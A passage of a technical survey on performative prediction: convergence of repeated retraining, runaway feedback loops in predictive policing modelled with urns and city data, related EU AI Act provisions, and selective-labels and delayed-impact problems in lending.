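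The condition comes from comparing two banks that retrain on populations a distance x apart. Their new models differ by at most (β/m)x. Their next populations differ by at most ε(1 + β/m)x, with εx coming from the different starting populations and ε(β/m)x from the different models. If ε(1 + β/m) < 1, each round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed proportion, so retraining converges to the same model and population from any starting point. In a population without memory, the εx term disappears, leaving the weaker condition εβ/m < 1 from Perdomo et al. (2020).

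An example from Brown and colleagues shows that the stricter condition is sometimes necessary. Everyone has the same outcome d, a number of at least 1, and

Tr(d, θ) = 1 + εd + εθ.

Under squared error, the best fit to the last population is θ = d, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εd, and each change is 2ε times the one before. With ε = 0.4, the outcome settles at 5. With ε = 0.6, it goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps rising, and the forecast error grows by 20% a round. If the institution had kept its first model, θ = 1, the outcome would have settled at 4 and the error would never have exceeded 3. If the population had no memory and its outcome were 1 + 0.6θ, retraining would have settled at 2.5.

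Delayed retraining, in which the institution waits until the population has almost settled before refitting the model, doesn't help here. The outcome settles at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so each refit multiplies the change by ε/(1 − ε), which also exceeds 1 once ε exceeds ½. Even when both methods converge, Brown and colleagues' guarantee for delayed retraining is slower, because the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of correct digits rather than in proportion to it. Delay can be useful elsewhere. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) credits Zrnic and colleagues with showing that updating the model on a different timescale from the population's response can stabilize learning.

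Retraining can converge even when the condition fails. The two-group bank's population carries over 75% of its previous state, so ε must be at least 0.75 and ε(1 + β/m) at least 1.5, yet the bank steadily approaches its stable model. The trouble is that ε has to cover both memory and influence. With separate limits, ε_d for the effect of the old population and ε_θ for the effect of the model, the same argument gives

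ε_d + ε_θβ/m < 1.

For the bank this is 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.8, the proportion of the gap that remains each year. Strong memory therefore doesn't prevent convergence if each new model has little enough influence.

Real institutions see samples instead of whole populations, and for them Brown and colleagues require ε to be half as large. The sample size in their guarantee also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Li and Wai study a less demanding procedure that adjusts the model slightly after each new case, while people are still adapting to earlier versions. Under similar limits on sensitivity, the model's expected squared distance from the stable model after k steps falls in proportion to 1/k. These results also assume that the institution eventually sees every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that convergence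 can fail when the institution sees outcomes only for the people it accepts.

### The distance from the best fixed model

Brown and colleagues also prove that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

2Lε/(m(1 − ε)),

where L limits how quickly the loss changes as the data change. Suppose the two models are a distance x apart. On the stable model's population, switching to the optimal model raises the loss by at least (m/2)x². The switch can pay off only by moving the population, which eventually moves by at most εx/(1 − ε) and so lowers the loss by at most L times that. The bound follows from comparing the two amounts. Memory enters through the factor 1/(1 − ε), because a change in the model moves the population by ε at once, by up to ε² more in the next round, and so on.

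For yes-or-no forecasts under the Brier score, L = 1 and m = 2. With ε = 0.1, stable and optimal forecasts differ by at most 11 percentage points. With ε = 0.75, the bound is 300 points, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100. Using separate limits for memory and influence gives a bound of 20 points for the bank, where the actual difference is 8.3 points.

"Optimal" here again means the best fixed model, so the bound does not cover policies that react to the state of the population.

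### Three groups of loan applicants

Brown and colleagues simulated retraining with three groups of borrowers who differ only in how late they respond. A bank uses 11 personal and financial features to predict who will get into financial difficulty within two years. To get a more favorable prediction, borrowers adjust the features they can change. The simulation ran for 300 rounds at three strengths of response.

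One experiment compared retraining every round with retraining every third round, by which time all the groups had responded to the current model. At the two lower strengths of the population's response, the delayed method needed fewer retrainings to converge. Retraining every round took less time at every strength, so the better choice depends on whether saving time or retraining less matters more. At the lower strengths, both methods also reached high accuracy long before their models stopped changing. At the highest strength, accuracy rose much more slowly under the delayed method.

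Brown and colleagues had expected that delaying retraining would reduce the slowest group's disadvantage. Over the first ten rounds, the delay only reduced the fastest group's lead in favourable predictions from 2.37% to 2.09%. They saw no clear advantage for either method, and the difference disappeared as the groups converged. Ten more runs with different starting samples gave similar results, except that retraining every round sometimes converged more slowly at the highest strength.

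In this simulation, borrowers change their features but not their chance of getting into difficulty. It can therefore test whether a bank can keep up with people who adapt to its model, but not whether retraining makes defaults more common, as retraining does in the two-group bank.

### Retraining when predictions have a strong influence

The convergence condition treats influence as something that must stay small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies predictions that largely bring about their own outcomes. For example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which raises their watch time. Hardt writes the average outcome as

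a·s + b·f,

where f is the prediction and s is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. Under squared error, retraining replaces f with a·s + b·f. If b lies between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at a·s/(1 − b). Hardt's example is a click that depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the predictions settle at s itself, although it takes 22 retrainings to remove nine-tenths of the initial error.

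If b is 1 or more, plain retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that penalizing large predictions prevents this. Adding c·f² to the loss divides each new prediction by 1 + c, so retraining converges whenever the size of b is below 1 + c. With a = 0.1, b = 1.5 and c = 3, the predictions settle at 0.04s and the outcomes at 0.16s. The platform ranks the videos correctly but predicts only a quarter of each one's actual value. A platform could accept that if it only needs a ranking, but a bank that sets interest rates by its forecasts needs accurate values.

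Removing the error would make matters worse here. The only accurate predictions are −0.2s. If s measures quality relative to the average, these predictions rank the worst videos first, and the platform's influence makes that ranking come true. Hardt shows how to calculate them from three successive models, but an institution that cares about quality should keep the inaccurate predictions.

The ranking also depends on the influence being equally strong for every item. Suppose one video has a signal (a·s) of 1 and an influence b of 0.5, and another has a signal of 0.8 and an influence of 0.7. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 2 and 2.67, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher.

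The price-forecasting service from the worked example follows the same kind of equation, even though its shops have memory. When it retrains, it forecasts the latest rate p, and the next rate is (1 − ρ)p + ρ/2, which does not depend on the response speed κ. If the forgetting rate ρ is above zero, the rate returns to its 50% baseline, however readily the shops follow forecasts. If ρ is zero, there is no signal to recover, and the rate stays where it began.

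Memory can also be in the training data. Hardt considers language models trained partly on text written by earlier models. If each round's training set contains 10% real text and 90% text from the latest model, the model's distance from the real distribution halves in about seven rounds. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds new text in the same proportions, the distance after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−0.1), so halving it requires multiplying the number of rounds by about a thousand.

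### When data depend on the whole history

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* drops all assumptions about how the population responds and weakens the definition of stability accordingly. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the populations that actually occurred. Any learning algorithm whose average ordinary regret tends to zero produces such a sequence. In the proof, the algorithm learns from one random case per round, and the differences between its loss on each case and its expected loss average out over time. This leaves only its average regret on the cases it saw, which tends to zero by assumption.

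For strongly convex losses, one such algorithm is retraining on all past data instead of only the latest. In the route forecast example, a service that fits only yesterday's traffic alternates between forecasting a jam and a clear road, and is wrong every day. If the service fits all past traffic instead, its forecasts approach one half and its loss falls from 1 to 0.25 a day, the lowest possible for those drivers. If the drivers respond a day late, its forecasts still approach one half and form a stable sequence, even though forecasts that alternated in step with the drivers would have no loss.

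Randomizing among several models also avoids a computational problem. When influence is strong, finding one stable model can be PPAD-hard, and researchers believe that such problems, which include computing Nash equilibria, have no efficient general solution. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, find a stable mixture of models with few deployments, which matters because a large platform may be able to release only a few dozen models a year. Each further digit of precision takes a roughly fixed number of additional deployments, whereas earlier methods multiplied the total with each digit. If influence is weak enough (εβ/m ≤ 1), averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo leave populations with memory to later work.

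Outside events can make retraining either more or less stable. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, a share w of the population comes from a source that the model doesn't affect, and the rest responds to the current model. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the current stable model by at most (1 − w)εβ/m. If εβ/m is 1.25, the original theorem does not guarantee convergence, but an unchanging outside share of 30% lowers the factor to 0.875, which guarantees convergence. If the outside source keeps changing, the stable model moves too, and the bound on retraining's total excess loss relative to the stable model grows with the distance that model moves.

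Simulations based on credit records of 30,000 people are consistent with this. A larger outside share reduced the excess loss from retraining when the outside population was fixed, but increased it when that population changed at random every round.

### Retraining compared with planning

Brown and colleagues consider retraining sensible, and full reinforcement learning unnecessary, if the population is not too sensitive to its own history or to the institution's choices. The two-group bank example supports this view. With a realistically weak influence of ε = 0.02, the stable model's long-run loss exceeds the best fixed model's by only about 0.00002.

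Even with ε = 0.2, retraining does well when random events move default rates by five percentage points a year. If the bank follows the latest rate, its average loss is 0.1833. The best fixed model has the same loss, because it is chosen to allow for its influence but does not adjust to the shocks. The best policy allows for its influence and adjusts to the shocks, and its average loss is 0.1791, about 2% lower. To improve on retraining, the bank would need to know how applicants respond, and if it uses a method that seeks the optimum, it may have to deploy worse models to find out.

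The price forecasts give the opposite result. With a response speed of 0.1 and a forgetting rate of 0.05, the convergence condition with separate limits holds (0.85 + 0.1 = 0.95), and retraining settles at 50%. Its loss there is 0.25, the highest long-run loss of any permanent forecast. A permanent forecast of 100% would have a loss of 0.167. The distance bound is too loose to help, since it allows a gap of 67 percentage points. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* also cites earlier work with examples of stable solutions that have the highest possible performative risk.

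But 50% is a poor state only by the service's own loss function. To reach the lower loss, the service would have to publish a forecast that is wrong by 17 percentage points and push most shops into raising their prices. Someone who wants honest forecasts should prefer retraining here because it doesn't do this.

Retraining can also lead to a bad outcome for the people concerned. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each accurate once published. Suppose higher forecasts always make a run more likely and 60% is the tipping point. A newspaper that starts at 59% and keeps retraining will drift down to 10%, while one that starts at 61% will drift up to 90%. Planning with the same loss function would not protect depositors, because both end points have the same Brier loss. The newspaper would need an objective that counts the harm of a bank run.

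## Predictive policing: runaway loops without a planner

Most guarantees for retraining assume that the institution eventually sees every outcome. A police department sees only the crimes that residents report and those that its officers discover, and officers discover crimes only where they patrol. If the department uses forecasts based on its records to decide where to patrol, those forecasts help determine which crimes it records next. This feedback can make one neighbourhood look increasingly dangerous compared with another, even if nobody intends it and the crime rates never change.

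### Patrols drawn from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces predictive policing to one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime and is labelled with the neighbourhood where the crime happened. Every morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to that neighbourhood and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball with the same label. A neighbourhood with 60% of the recorded crimes therefore has a 60% chance of getting the next patrol.

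The model assumes, in the department's favor, that officers discover crime at the true local rate and look equally hard in both places.

Suppose both neighbourhoods have a crime rate of 10%, but the urn starts with three balls for A and two for B. The officer makes a discovery about once every ten days. The table shows the urn's contents through three discoveries.

| Discoveries so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
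|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| A, A | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| A, A, B | 5 | 3 | 63% |

If the first discovery had been in B, A's chance would have fallen to 50%. Averaged over both possibilities it stays at 60%, so the urn doesn't tend to correct the initial imbalance. Each new ball also changes the shares less as the urn fills, and the shares eventually settle. Ensign and colleagues apply a theorem about such urns to show that A's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. The department therefore never learns that the rates are equal, however much data it collects. With three and two balls, A's final share averages 60% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and B ends up with the majority in 31% of runs. With 60 and 40 balls, the standard deviation is only 5 points, so the department will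 probably keep sending roughly 60% of its patrols to A.

### A one-point difference in crime rates

Now let A's rate be 10% and B's 11%. When patrols are split evenly, B produces 11 of every 21 new records, or 52.4%. Once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets the same share of the patrols and produces about 54.8% of the new records. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of old ones, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets 100% of the patrols, whereas allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give it 52.4%.

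The wait can be extremely long, however. On the average path, B's share rises from 50% to 90% only after the number of its records has grown about 30-billion-fold. If B's crime rate were twice A's, an 81-fold increase would be enough. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a department with two very similar neighbourhoods has a practical problem.

Forgetting old records speeds up the loop. Ensign and colleagues remove each ball with a probability of 1% a day to imitate PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts crime from a limited window of recent incidents. They estimate 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for two districts of Oakland, California. With those rates and their starting counts, the busier district gets over 90% of the patrols after 1,000 days on the average path, compared with about 70% if the department keeps every record. Forgetting returned the shops to a baseline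 in the price-forecasting example and weakened the forecaster's influence, but the urn has no baseline, so removing old balls only gives recent patrols more weight. If a neighbourhood's last ball is removed, the officer never goes there again.

### State, action and missing data

If we treat the urn model as a decision process, the state is the urn's contents, the action is the choice of neighbourhood, and the transition rule adds a ball when the officer discovers a crime. The policy is fixed because the neighbourhood is always chosen by drawing a ball. Patrols change only the data, and the true crime rates stay the same throughout, unlike default rates in the two-group bank, where forecasts change what borrowers do.

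This description includes no loss function or discount factor. The loop needs memory, because old records determine where the next patrol goes, and selective observation. The records would approach the true proportions if officers saw both neighbourhoods every day, or if the department ignored the urn and tossed a fair coin each morning to decide where to patrol.

The urn omits crimes in the neighbourhood that the officer did not visit, as well as the number of patrols. Suppose the officer discovers 90 crimes on 900 visits to A and 10 crimes on 100 visits to B. The urn gains nine times as many balls for A as for B, but dividing crimes by visits gives 10% for both.

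### Correcting for where patrols went

Ensign and colleagues' correction makes up for the missing patrol counts without changing the forecasting software. When the officer discovers a crime, the department draws another ball and adds the new record only if the ball is for a different area from the one where the crime was discovered. If 90% of the balls belong to A, the department discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B, so in the example it keeps 9 of A's 90 records and 9 of B's 10.

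If A and B have shares a and b of the balls and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance of adding a ball is a·λ_A·b for A and b·λ_B·a for B. Both contain the product ab, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. With rates of 10% for A and 11% for B, B's share now converges to 52.4%.

This method discards data, leaving the department with only 18 of 100 records in the example. The department could instead keep every record and weight it by the inverse of the patrol probability, as survey statisticians do for samples drawn with unequal probabilities. Neither method works for a neighbourhood that police never patrol, because there are no discoveries to keep or reweight.

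A corrected forecast may also fail to change what officers do. *All Cops Are Bayesian* reports an experiment in which police officers predicted which neighbourhood had more crime. Their accuracy fell by 36 percentage points when they had to adjust for differences in reporting rates. An algorithm that made the adjustment for them did not improve their predictions, because officers who neglected these differences overrode its advice.

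### Residents' reports

Residents' reports reach the department regardless of where the officer is, so they limit the loop. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn every day, at the true crime rates, and give reports and discoveries adjustable weights. With equal weights, the loop no longer runs away, but it still exaggerates the difference between districts. By their formula, 59.9% of patrols go to the busier of the two Oakland districts, whose true share of crime is 56.7%. When they pair the busier district with a randomly chosen one, it gets 65.9% of patrols and has 61.0% of the crime.

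The size of the error depends on the share of records that come from patrols. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses supply about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%. If crimes discovered by patrols made up 7% of the records in the second Oakland comparison, the busier district would get 61.7% of patrols, less than one percentage point too many. The loop should be much stronger for drug offences, because a drug sale has no victim to report it, while burglary victims usually have a reason to call the police.

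Deterrence can reverse the loop. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 burglaries and residents report 40. If extra patrols prevent 10, residents report 36 of the remaining 90. Recorded crime rises only if officers discover more than 4 of the 54 unreported burglaries. If they discover fewer than 4, recorded crime falls and the department sends fewer patrols there next time, so the forecast is partly self-defeating.

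### What a planner would do with the same urn

The patrol rule in the urn model has no long-term objective. A department that planned ahead might break the feedback loop or entrench it, depending on its objective.

Suppose the department wants to maximize recorded crime. If it knows that the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, it sends every patrol to B, and the urn model ends up there too without any planning. If it doesn't know the rates, a longer horizon makes exploration worthwhile. For example, let A's rate be 10%, and let B's be either 5% or 14% with equal probability. A month of 30 patrols yields an expected 3 discoveries in A and 2.85 in B, so a department that considers only the current month never visits B. If a month in B would reveal its rate, the department could then send all its patrols to the neighbourhood with the higher rate. It would expect 0.15 fewer discoveries in the first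 month but an average of 0.6 more in every later month, so exploring B is worthwhile for any monthly discount factor above 0.2.

Rewarding forecast accuracy can instead lock patrols into A, the neighbourhood with less crime. If the department forecasts whether each day's patrol will record a crime, its best possible Brier loss is 0.0979 in B and 0.0900 in A. A planner that chooses both forecasts and patrols therefore sends every patrol to A, where outcomes are more predictable. Every forecast is honest, but the planner lowers its loss by choosing which outcomes it will be scored on. Scoring it on the recorded crimes of both neighbourhoods would not help, because a neighbourhood without patrols or residents' reports has no recorded crime and is perfectly predictable.

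If the forecasts are instead scored later against a survey of victims that covers all crimes in both neighbourhoods, patrols can lower the loss only by improving the department's estimates. The average squared error of a rate estimated from n patrols is q(1 − q)/n, where q is the true rate. The sum of the two errors is smallest when the department sends about 49% of its patrols to A and 51% to B.

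Patrols don't affect crime in this model, so a planner that wants to reduce crime has no reason to prefer any allocation. If they did deter crime, the planner would need to know how many crimes one more patrol would prevent in each place, which may require experiments. Recorded crime is a poor guide, since a patrol can prevent some offences while discovering others. If the benefit of extra patrols in one place declines quickly enough, the best plan divides them between neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues have a different goal, which is to allocate patrols in proportion to crime. They justify it with the case of a department that has exactly enough officers to stop all crime.

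### Simulations on city data

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared Oakland's police records with estimates of drug use from a public-health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Bias already in the records is enough to produce this disparity without a feedback loop. To test for feedback, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas then grew over time.

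PredPol has said that it doesn't use drug offences or arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, and that even representative data would become unrepresentative under the algorithm. That follows if patrols add records, as the simulation assumes, but the simulation doesn't establish whether patrols add 20% to burglary records, or add any.

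Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol with their Oakland rates, retraining it daily on the previous 180 days. Over 300 one-year runs, its patrol shares varied widely and did not approach the true proportions. After they filtered the discoveries, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct values.

In *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights tested more patrol rules on artificial data. Two districts had equal crime rates but started with 20% and 80% of the patrols. A rule that allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept this division, as the urn with many balls would. A simple machine-learning classifier sent every patrol to the district that started with 80% after about 40 weeks. In ten runs that started with an even split, the classifier still ended up sending every patrol to one district, five times to each. One of these runs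 took more than 400 weeks.

FRA also found that patrols could concentrate in the district with less crime if its crimes were easier to observe, or if its residents reported crimes more than twice as often as those in the other district and the true crime rates were similar. Limiting extreme predictions helped somewhat against the loops, but correcting the historical data alone did little. The simulations were fully automated, and FRA stresses that real police departments have people who can question the forecasts.

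Older methods can create feedback loops too. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol's method with hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest. They simulated 300 days in eight settings. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven settings and was also the fairest by most measures, but it amplified bias faster than the maps did. By the last day, a hot-spot map with a long crime history detected the most crimes in six settings. A short trial could therefore favour a method that does worse in the long run. In some settings the patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods, so the direction found in Oakland does not hold for every city.

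Using only victims' reports keeps patrol discoveries out of the forecasts, but the forecasts can still be biased when victims in some districts report a smaller share of crimes. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents. Between 13% and 33% of victims reported crimes, depending on the district. The study fitted a model similar to PredPol's and selected the 50 grid cells with the highest predicted crime each day. In Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, the model selected 20.4% as many cells as it would have with complete crime data. In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it selected 126.1% as many.

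No simulated patrol influenced these records, so the misallocation did not come from a runaway loop. Ensign and colleagues' filter would not remove it, because the filter applies only to discoveries. Dividing each district's forecasts by its reporting rate brought the number of selected cells closer to the correct number, but the selected cells within a district were often wrong. Correcting the selection would require reporting rates for hundreds of small areas.

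### Evidence from real patrols

The most direct evidence on arrests comes from a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the source picked at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in the divisions were similar or slightly lower on algorithm days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. The algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

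This is evidence that the algorithm did not immediately increase ethnic disparities compared with analysts' maps. It is a weak test for a slow loop, because algorithm and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, and a distortion that built up over months could have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that either kind of map led to fair arrests, and they lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, so the extra arrests didn't automatically feed its next forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for a system trained on arrests or discretionary offences. Akpinar and colleagues note that Brantingham's team was affiliated with PredPol.

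Other field studies suggest that the urn model's fixed crime rates are often unrealistic. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) finds that patrols directed by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large US jurisdiction. Akpinar and colleagues describe a Pittsburgh trial that reported a 34% fall in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots, with only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols. So few arrests would have provided almost no data for a feedback loop based on arrests. But deterrence is not assured. R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

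### The rules in 2025 and 2026

European law restricts forecasts about people more than forecasts about places. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days after it took effect, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines place location-based prediction outside the ban if it doesn't profile individuals. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

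Article 15 of the Act also addresses feedback loops, by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs. FRA pointed out in 2022 that the draft rule did not cover place-based policing systems. The final Act's list of high-risk police uses covers assessments of people and evidence, so it still leaves out forecasts that concern only places. A forecasting system that behaved like the urn model and sent every patrol to one neighbourhood could therefore fall outside both provisions, although general laws against discrimination would still apply.

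According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the starting dates of the high-risk rules for the systems they do cover and added two new prohibitions. The existing prohibitions became enforceable in August 2025, but in early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action. Place-based forecasting was already routine in parts of Europe before the Act. FRA reported in 2022 that the Dutch police were using a system called CAS nationwide to rate the risk of crime in squares of 125 by 125 metres.

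## Lending: short-sighted and far-sighted approval rules

A bank has the same missing-data problem as the police department in the urn model, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its approval rule therefore determines which data it will have when it next revises the rule. Approvals also change the pool of people who apply later, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. A longer horizon gives the bank a reason to use its approvals both to learn more about borrowers and to change their scores.

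### Wrong rejections leave no trace

A bank's records show which approved applicants defaulted, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. As a result, the bank can find reasons in its own data to tighten its approval rules, but rarely to loosen them.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) uses FICO scores, a credit rating common in the United States, to illustrate the problem. It simulates a new bank that needs 70% of its borrowers to repay to break even, but doesn't know how repayment varies with the score. The bank lends to everyone above an initial cutoff, fits a model to the outcomes and then approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. When the initial cutoff was 650 or more, on a scale that starts at 300, the resulting rules were essentially useless,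 however much data the bank collected. Lower initial cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal rules.

Retraining may not fix a lending rule that is too strict, because many learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If the bank's model fits the approved borrowers perfectly, it makes no errors on that data, so the bank keeps rejecting the same kinds of people. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that such a bank cannot reach the best rule, even if that rule is a simple cutoff that its model could represent.

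### The information value of a loan

A far-sighted bank might approve a loan that it expects to lose money on, because seeing the outcome will improve its later decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) calculates when this is worthwhile for a group of applicants whom the bank can't tell apart. A repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c, so c is the repayment rate at which the bank breaks even. The bank doesn't know the group's true repayment rate, which never changes.

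The state of this decision process is the bank's evidence: n outcomes, of which s were repayments. Both numbers can include imaginary past loans that represent the bank's initial beliefs. The estimated repayment rate is p̂ = s/n, and the value of being in this state is

V(n, s) = max{ 0, p̂ − c + γ[p̂V(n + 1, s + 1) + (1 − p̂)V(n + 1, s)] }.

The zero is the value of rejecting the applicant. The bank learns nothing from a rejection, so it has the same evidence when the next applicant arrives and rejects that one too. Lending brings an expected profit of p̂ − c now and one more outcome to learn from. If p̂ is below c, the discounted term is entirely information value, because a bank that could not learn would never lend to this group again.

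Suppose the bank breaks even at 70%, and its evidence amounts to two repayments in three loans. The estimated rate is 66.7%, so the next loan loses 0.033 on average, and a short-sighted bank rejects the applicant. If the bank lends and the borrower repays, the estimate rises to 75%, and each later loan has an expected profit of 0.05. If the borrower defaults, the estimate falls to 50% and the bank can stop. Lending once, and continuing only after a repayment, has a value of

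−1/30 + (2/3)(0.05)γ/(1 − γ),

which is positive when γ exceeds 0.5. With γ = 0.9 it is 0.267, eight times the initial expected loss. The bank can do slightly better by also stopping later if defaults accumulate, which lowers the threshold to about γ = 0.45.

The discount factor is per applicant, not per year. A bank with 1,000 applicants a year that discounts next year's profits by 10% has a γ of about 0.9999, so even a rather impatient bank should often experiment. But the model assumes the bank learns each outcome before the next applicant arrives. Real loans take months or years to repay, which makes the information less valuable.

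Information also loses value as evidence accumulates. Suppose the bank has seen 200 repayments in 300 loans. The estimated rate is still 66.7%, but one more outcome would hardly change it. Even if the next loan revealed the true rate exactly, knowing it would be worth only about 0.013 with γ = 0.9, less than the expected loss of 0.033, so the bank should reject the applicant. Wei proves that the lowest acceptable estimate rises towards c as n grows, so approval standards tighten. The bank may therefore reject a later applicant with the same estimated chance of repaying as an early applicant it approved, which Wei calls a kind of "sequence unfairness".

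Under the optimal policy, a bank can also stop lending to a group that would mostly repay. With γ = 0.5, the bank in the example stops lending after a single default. Even if 80% of the group would repay, there is a 20% chance that the first applicant defaults and the bank rejects everyone after that. Wei shows that a bank maximizing its long-run average profit should instead always keep some chance of approving the next applicant, because the losses from learning don't affect an average over an infinite horizon.

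*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) also covers applicants with different characteristics. If there are finitely many combinations of characteristics, the method runs one such policy for each combination. Otherwise, it uses a classifier to estimate the rate and resamples the data to gauge how much evidence supports that estimate. In experiments on synthetic and real data with finitely many combinations, the method consistently earned more than the alternatives without any tuning.

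### Approving some applicants at random

Kilbertus and colleagues propose "exploring" policies, which give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The bank can then reweight its repayment records, just as the police department could reweight its crime records. With enough data, it can find the best rule, whichever exploring policy it started with. The bank could still approve everyone with a high score, and it could approve every twentieth low-scoring applicant instead of choosing them at random.

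Low approval chances make the estimates noisy. If 200 people with low scores apply and the bank approves 10, a single default changes the group's estimated repayment rate by 10 percentage points. Kilbertus and colleagues also leave the cost of the exploratory loans out of their objective, whereas Wei includes it. Wei's discounted policy needs no random decisions, which applicants might find objectionable, but a bank using it can permanently stop learning, unlike one that keeps exploring.

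### Loans that change borrowers' scores

So far, lending has changed only what the bank knows. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study how it changes the borrowers. For a group of people, let π(x) be the share with credit score x, τ(x) the share of those people whom the bank approves, and Δ(x) the expected change in the score of an approved borrower. The group's average score then changes by

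Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

where the sum runs over all scores. The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative. The model assumes that rejection leaves scores unchanged on average.

In the experiments, a repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. If someone with score x repays with probability ρ(x), the expected change in their score is Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)), which is positive when ρ(x) exceeds two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment needs a repayment rate of 80% to break even. Loans to people with a repayment rate between 67% and 80% therefore raise the group's average score but lose the bank money.

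In an invented group of 100 people, twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, thirty have a 70% chance and fifty have a 40% chance. The table gives profit in units of the interest on one repaid loan.

| Whom the bank approves | Change in the group's average score | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 most likely to repay | +10.5 | 10 |
| The 50 most likely to repay | +12.75 | −5 |
| All 100 | −17.25 | −105 |

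A bank that maximizes this round's profit approves 20 people. The group's average score would rise most if the bank approved 50, and would fall if it approved more than about 71. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing bank never causes a decline if every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. That condition is plausible when a default costs the bank far more than a repayment earns, but it also requires a moderate score penalty for default. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 1,000 points instead of 150, even loans to the safest borrowers in the example would reduce the average.

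Fairness rules can increase lending beyond the point where it helps. One common rule, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates in all groups. If a much larger group has an approval rate of 80%, a bank that follows this rule may approve close to 80% of the invented group too, and that group's average score will fall. Another rule, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates among those who would repay. Liu and colleagues show that this rule can also lower a group's average score, and that it sometimes leads a bank to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than maximizing profit would.

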